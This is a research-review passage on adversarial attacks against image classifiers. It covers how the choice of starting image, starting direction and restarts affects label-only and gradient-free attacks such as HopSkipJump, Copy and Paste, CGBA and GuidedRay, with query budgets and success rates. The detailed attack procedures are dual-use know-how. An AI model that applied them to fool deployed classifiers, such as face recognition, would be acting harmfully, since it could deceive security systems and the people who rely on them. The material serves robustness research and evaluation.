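Starting from the unaltered photograph can also work well without gradients. *Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) copies small groups of pixels to random places in the same photograph and keeps changes that lower the network's confidence in the correct label. Its untargeted success rate was between 98.0% and 100% on six undefended networks.

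Each round of Pomponi and colleagues' attack tests up to 50 changes to the best image so far and passes the best result to the next round. They use the word "restarts", but the attack never returns to a new random start. With single-pixel changes on a CIFAR-10 network, 100 rounds succeeded on 98.2% of photographs, while a version that accepted every improvement immediately succeeded on 94.3%, even with 10,000 queries. That gain came from choosing each change more carefully, so it isn't evidence for random restarts.

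### Restarts in current evaluations

Recent evaluations often combine different attacks instead of relying on many restarts of one. In 2025, *RODEO* used AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that AutoAttack's developers found Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks on all nine MNIST models they tested. Combining different attacks also fits the advice of Carlini and colleagues, who considered PGD nearly identical to an older version without the random first step and recommended adding a different kind of attack over running both.

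Restarts still help an attack achieve the last few successes on a robust model. One long-standing test is an adversarially trained MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Tashiro and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 90.06% with 20 ODI restarts of 42 steps each. A tuned attack with 1,000 restarts of 1,050 steps each reduced it to 88.13%. The extra 1.9 points took 1,250 times as many steps, and some of the gain came from better tuning and longer runs.

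Two results on the same network allow a rough comparison between many short runs and a few long ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times with 20,000 queries each and reached 88.25%. Roith and colleagues split the same total, one million queries per digit, into five runs of 10,000 to 400,000 queries and reached 88.53% with consensus-based optimisation. The difference of 28 digits in 10,000 doesn't show which split is better, because the two teams used different searches, but 50 starting points gave at most a small advantage over five.

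Most of these measurements come from models built before 2021. Restarts could help an attack either more or less against a newer robust model, depending on how useful the model's gradients are.

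## How much does the start matter when the attacker sees only labels?

When an attacker sees only labels, the start strongly affects how many queries the attack needs but has less effect on whether it eventually succeeds. In one ImageNet test, a better start cut the median number of queries for a targeted attack from 5,485 to 1,541. By 15,000 queries, the attack had succeeded on 90% of photographs with the better start and 80% with the other. The main exception is a minority of photographs on which the attack gets stuck. More queries barely help with these, but a different start might.

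### Why begin at the far end?

Small changes to the cat photograph rarely change its label, so a label-only attacker learns almost nothing from them. Label-only attacks therefore have to search in the narrow region around the decision boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains.

An attacker who starts from the picture of the cat has no gradient to follow towards "toaster" and may never reach that boundary. Starting from a photograph of a toaster makes the boundary easy to find, because the straight line between the two pictures has a different label at each end and so must cross the boundary somewhere.

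Because the starting image already has the label the attacker wants, the attack fails only if the image is still too far from the cat image when the queries run out. Success rates for these attacks therefore depend on both the distance threshold and the number of queries allowed.

### From the start to the boundary

The Boundary Attack takes a random walk towards the source photograph, with each step moving sideways and then slightly towards it. Brendel and colleagues adjust the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them keep the wanted label, as one would expect if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. The walk converges slowly, taking an average of 1.2 million queries per photograph in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, although far fewer were enough to make the change almost invisible.

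Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, replaced most of this guessing with a binary search and an estimate of the boundary's direction. Suppose the toaster and cat photographs are 80 apart in L2 distance, and the classifier labels a blend of the two "toaster" if it contains more than 36% toaster. The search would begin like this:

| Query | Share of toaster in the blend | Label |
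|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Toaster |
| 2 | 25% | Tabby cat |
| 3 | 37.5% | Toaster |
| 4 | 31.25% | Tabby cat |
| 5 | 34.4% | Tabby cat |

After five queries, the attacker knows the boundary is between 34.4% and 37.5%. The attacker keeps the 37.5% blend, which has the wanted label and is at a distance of 30 from the cat. Each further query halves the range where the boundary could be.

A toaster photograph further from the cat can still be a better start. If a photograph is 100 away from the cat, but blends of the two are still labelled "toaster" until the toaster's share falls to 20%, the search along those blends ends only 20 from the cat. The attacker can't find this out without querying the classifier.

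At this point the picture looks like a double exposure. HopSkipJump then estimates which way leads deeper into the "toaster" region. It adds B small random patterns to the boundary image x, queries each result and calculates

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

Here u_b is a random pattern, δ is its size, and φ is +1 if the image keeps the wanted label and −1 if it loses it. The average v points roughly away from the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, halving the step if the image loses the label, and then runs another binary search towards the cat photograph. The first estimate of v uses 100 patterns, and later ones use more. If the attacker estimated v at the cat photograph itself, φ would be −1 for almost every pattern and v would be meaningless.

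HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, its median L2 distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

### Noise for any wrong label, a photograph for a chosen one

The two attacks choose their starts in much the same way. For untargeted attacks, Brendel and colleagues start from uniform noise that the classifier mislabels, while Chen and colleagues blend the source photograph with uniform noise and gradually increase the share of noise until the label changes, so their start already contains some of the photograph. For targeted attacks, both teams start from a picture of the target class. (One sentence in Chen and colleagues' description of the algorithm has the two conventions the wrong way round, but their experimental settings are clear.)

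Noise works as a starting image for untargeted attacks because the classifier has to give it some label, and with many classes that label is rarely the same as the photograph's. It can fail when there are few classes. The CIFAR-10 network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested classified about half of the noise images it labeled with high confidence as frogs, so an attacker with a photograph of a frog might have to draw several noise images to get one with a different label.

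This uneven labelling is a bigger problem for targeted attacks. The same network never confidently labelled plain noise as an airplane, so noise would be a poor place to look for a starting image with that label. Blank images are even more limited. Each shade of grey has only one label, so all 256 shades could provide starts for at most 256 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and probably far fewer.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a picture of the target class helps. For each source photograph, they noted whether each pixel value was higher or lower in a reference photograph. They then moved every source value in that direction by the same amount, increasing the amount until the target label appeared or the pixel values reached their limits. The table shows how often the target label appeared for 5,000 source photographs per dataset.

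| Dataset | Reference from another class | Reference from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

A reference photograph from the target class was nearly twice as likely to work as one from another class on CIFAR-10, and about 19 times as likely on ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes. It still failed about 90% of the time on ImageNet, because this method keeps the direction of each pixel's change but not its size. The path therefore doesn't lead to the reference photograph. An ordinary blend ends at that photograph, so it always reaches the target label. The references from other classes were all photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how well noise or blank images would have worked.

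Targeted attacks also remain further from the source image. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance after 1,000 queries was 9.75 for untargeted attacks and 71.99 for targeted ones. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.84 and 10.95. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the stricter goal and partly to starting from an arbitrary picture of the target class, which may trap the search in a poor local minimum. Their experiments changed the goal and the start together, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

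### Pasting part of the target into the source

In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) ran the clearest test of how the starting image affects a label-only attack. They reasoned that a good start should be close to the source photograph and differ from it in only a small area, so the attack has fewer pixels to correct. For example, a photograph of a lion differs from a source photograph of a water bottle almost everywhere. If the attacker instead pastes only the lion's face onto the bottle photograph, most of its pixels already match the source.

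They used a second network, Inception-ResNet, to map which pixels in a target photograph mattered most to the network's prediction. They smoothed the map into solid patches, then made 50 candidates per source by pasting patches from several target photographs into the source at random sizes and positions. They submitted the candidates to the attacked classifier, closest to the source first, and started the attack from the first one that received the target label. This usually took no more than ten tries, and every source photograph got a valid start.

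The test attacked an Inception-v3 classifier using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class. The attack was a faster version of the Boundary Attack that is biased towards smooth changes and concentrates on areas where the current image differs from the source. An attempt counted as successful if the L2 distance fell below 25.89, an average change of about 13 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. The baseline starting image was the closest available photograph of the target class, which should be harder to beat than a random one. All figures include the queries used to find a starting image.

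| Queries allowed | Closest target photograph | Pasted patch | Pasted patch, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 29% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 38% | 49% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 46% | 75% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% |
| 15,000 | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Median queries until success | 5,485 | 1,541 | 1,028 |

Changing only the starting image reduced the median number of queries by 72%. Also tuning the attack's settings to suit the new start increased the reduction to 81%, so most of the gain came from the start.

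The pasted patch had its greatest relative advantage when queries were scarce. With 500 queries, it succeeded about seven times as often as the whole photograph. The gap in percentage points was widest at 2,500 queries, at 38 points. By 15,000 queries it had narrowed to 10 points, though the patch still halved the failure rate, from 20% to 10%. The table doesn't show whether the gap would have closed with more queries.

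The patches were both closer to the source and confined to a smaller area, and the test doesn't separate these two advantages. The benefit of a smaller area probably depends on the attack, since this version of the Boundary Attack uses areas that already match the source. An attack that always changes the whole picture might gain less from a patch.

### Should a picture of two things count?

Some of the starting images made by pasting were already within the distance limit. In one example, a photograph of a wombat with part of a snake pasted into it met the criterion for "garter snake" after a single query, before the attack had changed anything.

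The L2 limit allows this because it restricts the total change, not how visible the change is. If a patch differs from the pixels it covers by 0.3 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a patch of about 50 × 50 pixels would just fit within the limit of 25.89 and be easily visible in a 299 × 299 picture.

Diehl and colleagues object to their own result, arguing that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial, since either label is reasonable. They suggest that future tests use classifiers that can report several objects, or at least consider more than the top label. They also suggest replacing L2 distance with measures based on human perception.

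The objection applies most strongly to the successes at low query counts, some of which needed little or no search. Some of the speed-up is real, because in other examples the attack made the pasted patch almost invisible in fewer than 1,000 queries while keeping the target label. A stricter distance limit would have shown how much of the advantage remains when the final picture has to look unaltered.

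### Choosing among several target photographs

An attacker with several photographs of the target class can also test which one makes the best start. *CGBA* describes a way to do this with few queries. The attacker runs a binary search from the first photograph and records how far the boundary is from the source. For each of the other photographs, the attacker moves the same distance from the source towards that photograph and makes one query. If the resulting image has the target label, the boundary is closer in that direction, and another binary search finds it. Otherwise, the attacker tries the next photograph.

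On ImageNet, starting from a single random photograph used about 20 queries and gave a first boundary image at a distance of about 85 from the source. Choosing among 50 photographs used about 110 extra queries and reduced this distance by more than 30.

The number of extra queries is low because few photographs need a full search. In a random order, an average of about 3.5 of the 49 later photographs will beat all the earlier ones. At 20 queries per binary search, those photographs take about 70 queries. The single tests add 49, for a total of about 119, which is close to the reported number.

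Without this selection, the targeted version of the attack, CGBA-H, took 1,000 queries to reach a median distance of 56 on a ResNet-50 from a random photograph. Choosing a good photograph achieved roughly the same distance in about 130 queries. A distance of 55 is still an average change of about 36 per pixel value, so most of the reduction remains to be done. The attack reached small perturbations sooner from the better start, even with the extra queries included.

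The method needs 50 photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class. These are easy to find for "toaster" but may be impossible to find for a private person's face. Ozbulak and colleagues found that source images differ in how easily an attack can move them. Starting photographs differ in the same way, but the attacker can choose a different one without changing the source.

### When the attack gets stuck

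More queries can't always make up for a bad start. In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) looked for "hard cases", pairs of source and starting photographs for which an attack's result was still a large L2 distance from the source after 50,000 queries. For CIFAR-10 they mostly used a threshold of 0.9, an average change of about 4 per pixel value. This change looks small, but it is several times larger than these attacks usually need.

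In one hard case, with a car as the source and "dog" as the target, doubling the budget to 100,000 queries did not bring the image any closer to the car. Which photograph makes the better start can depend on the attack. In another test with a car and two dog photographs, the Boundary Attack did better starting from one dog photograph, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT did better from the other. Sign-OPT is a label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the source.

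Vo and colleagues then took 100 hard pairs for the Boundary Attack and 100 for the other two attacks. They replaced each starting photograph with ten others and gave every run 50,000 queries. The final distance often varied widely between the ten starts. They chose these pairs because the attacks had struggled with them, so the spread shows how much the start can matter in bad cases, not in typical ones. It is unclear whether all ten starts for a source showed the same class. If they didn't, some of the spread came from differences in the target class rather than in the starting photograph.

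Their own attack, RamBoAttack, was much less sensitive to the start. It begins like HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT, but when progress stalls, it moves small square blocks of the image towards the source and keeps the changes that preserve the target label. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, it left about a tenth as many hard cases as the earlier attacks. Much of the effect of a bad start therefore came from how those attacks searched.

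These results seem to conflict with Brendel and colleagues' statement that the Boundary Attack is "very stable" with respect to its starting point. Their evidence was ten untargeted attacks on one photograph, which ended at two different solutions about equally far from the original. Those attacks could end at any wrong label and ran until they converged. Vo and colleagues ran targeted attacks that started from photographs, with a limited number of queries and image pairs chosen to be difficult. The attack could easily be stable in Brendel and colleagues' experiments but not in Vo and colleagues'.

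Untargeted attacks can also depend somewhat on the start. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) attacked one MNIST digit from about 400 random starts. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack nearly always ended with an L2 distance between 1.41 and 1.47, while the results of Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. Xiao and colleagues suggest that label-only attacks are more sensitive to the start because they can move only along the decision boundary, whereas a gradient attack can also cross it. Sign-OPT's results varied much more, from 0.5 to 1.5, on gradient-boosted decision trees, a type of classifier whose output changes in jumps.

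The obvious remedy is to run the attack from many starts and keep the best result. The next table shows the resources this required on 100 MNIST digits, where success means an L2 distance below 1.0.

| Method | Starts | Average distance | Success rate | Queries per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1 | 1.07 | 49% | 25,456 |
| Sign-OPT | 30 | 0.98 | 57% | 771,283 |
| Sign-OPT | 100 | 0.91 | 65% | 2,567,382 |
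| BOSH with Sign-OPT | 30 | 0.91 | 67% | 252,014 |

With 100 starts, Sign-OPT succeeded on 16 more digits but used about 100 times as many queries. As with random restarts of PGD, when one run failed on a digit, the others tended to fail too. Xiao and colleagues designed BOSH to avoid finishing every run. It drops the least promising runs early and replaces them with new ones near the best results so far. This gave slightly better results than 100 full runs with a tenth of the queries. The best final direction usually came from a replacement rather than an original start, so the quality of any single start mattered less.

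### Starting directions in recent attacks

Several recent attacks start from a direction instead of an image. RayS and its successor ADBA describe a perturbation as a list of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel value, and look for the list that reaches a wrong label with the smallest change. Both begin with all plus signs, which brightens the whole photograph evenly. At full strength this would turn it white, so the far end of the search is a blank image instead of noise.

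Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that most earlier work neglected the start. They consider noise, random images and the all-plus direction poor choices for an attacker with fewer than about 100 queries. They instead measure how much smooth shading and fine detail the source photograph contains, then generate a random pattern with a suitable mix of the two, which takes no queries. They prove that, under their assumptions, this pattern points closer to the direction of the true gradient's signs than a random one does. In their measurements, it is also closer to the boundary. Like Square Attack's stripes, the pattern uses structure that a classifier is likely to be sensitive to.

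Their full attack beat earlier ones, especially with few queries. But it also uses a new search method that keeps the pattern's connected areas together, so that result doesn't show how much the start contributed.

These methods suit untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. When Yuan and colleagues adapted RayS to targeted attacks, it didn't consistently beat existing ones. Their own attack, GuidedRay, makes varied copies of one or more target-class photographs, turns each copy into a direction and tests that direction with a single query. The variety matters because similar directions tend to fail together.

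GuidedRay had the highest success rate of the six attacks tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries. It found a usable first direction more often than RayS and with fewer queries. However, RayS had no target photograph, so this comparison doesn't show how much of GuidedRay's advantage came from varied starts and how much came from having a picture of the target.
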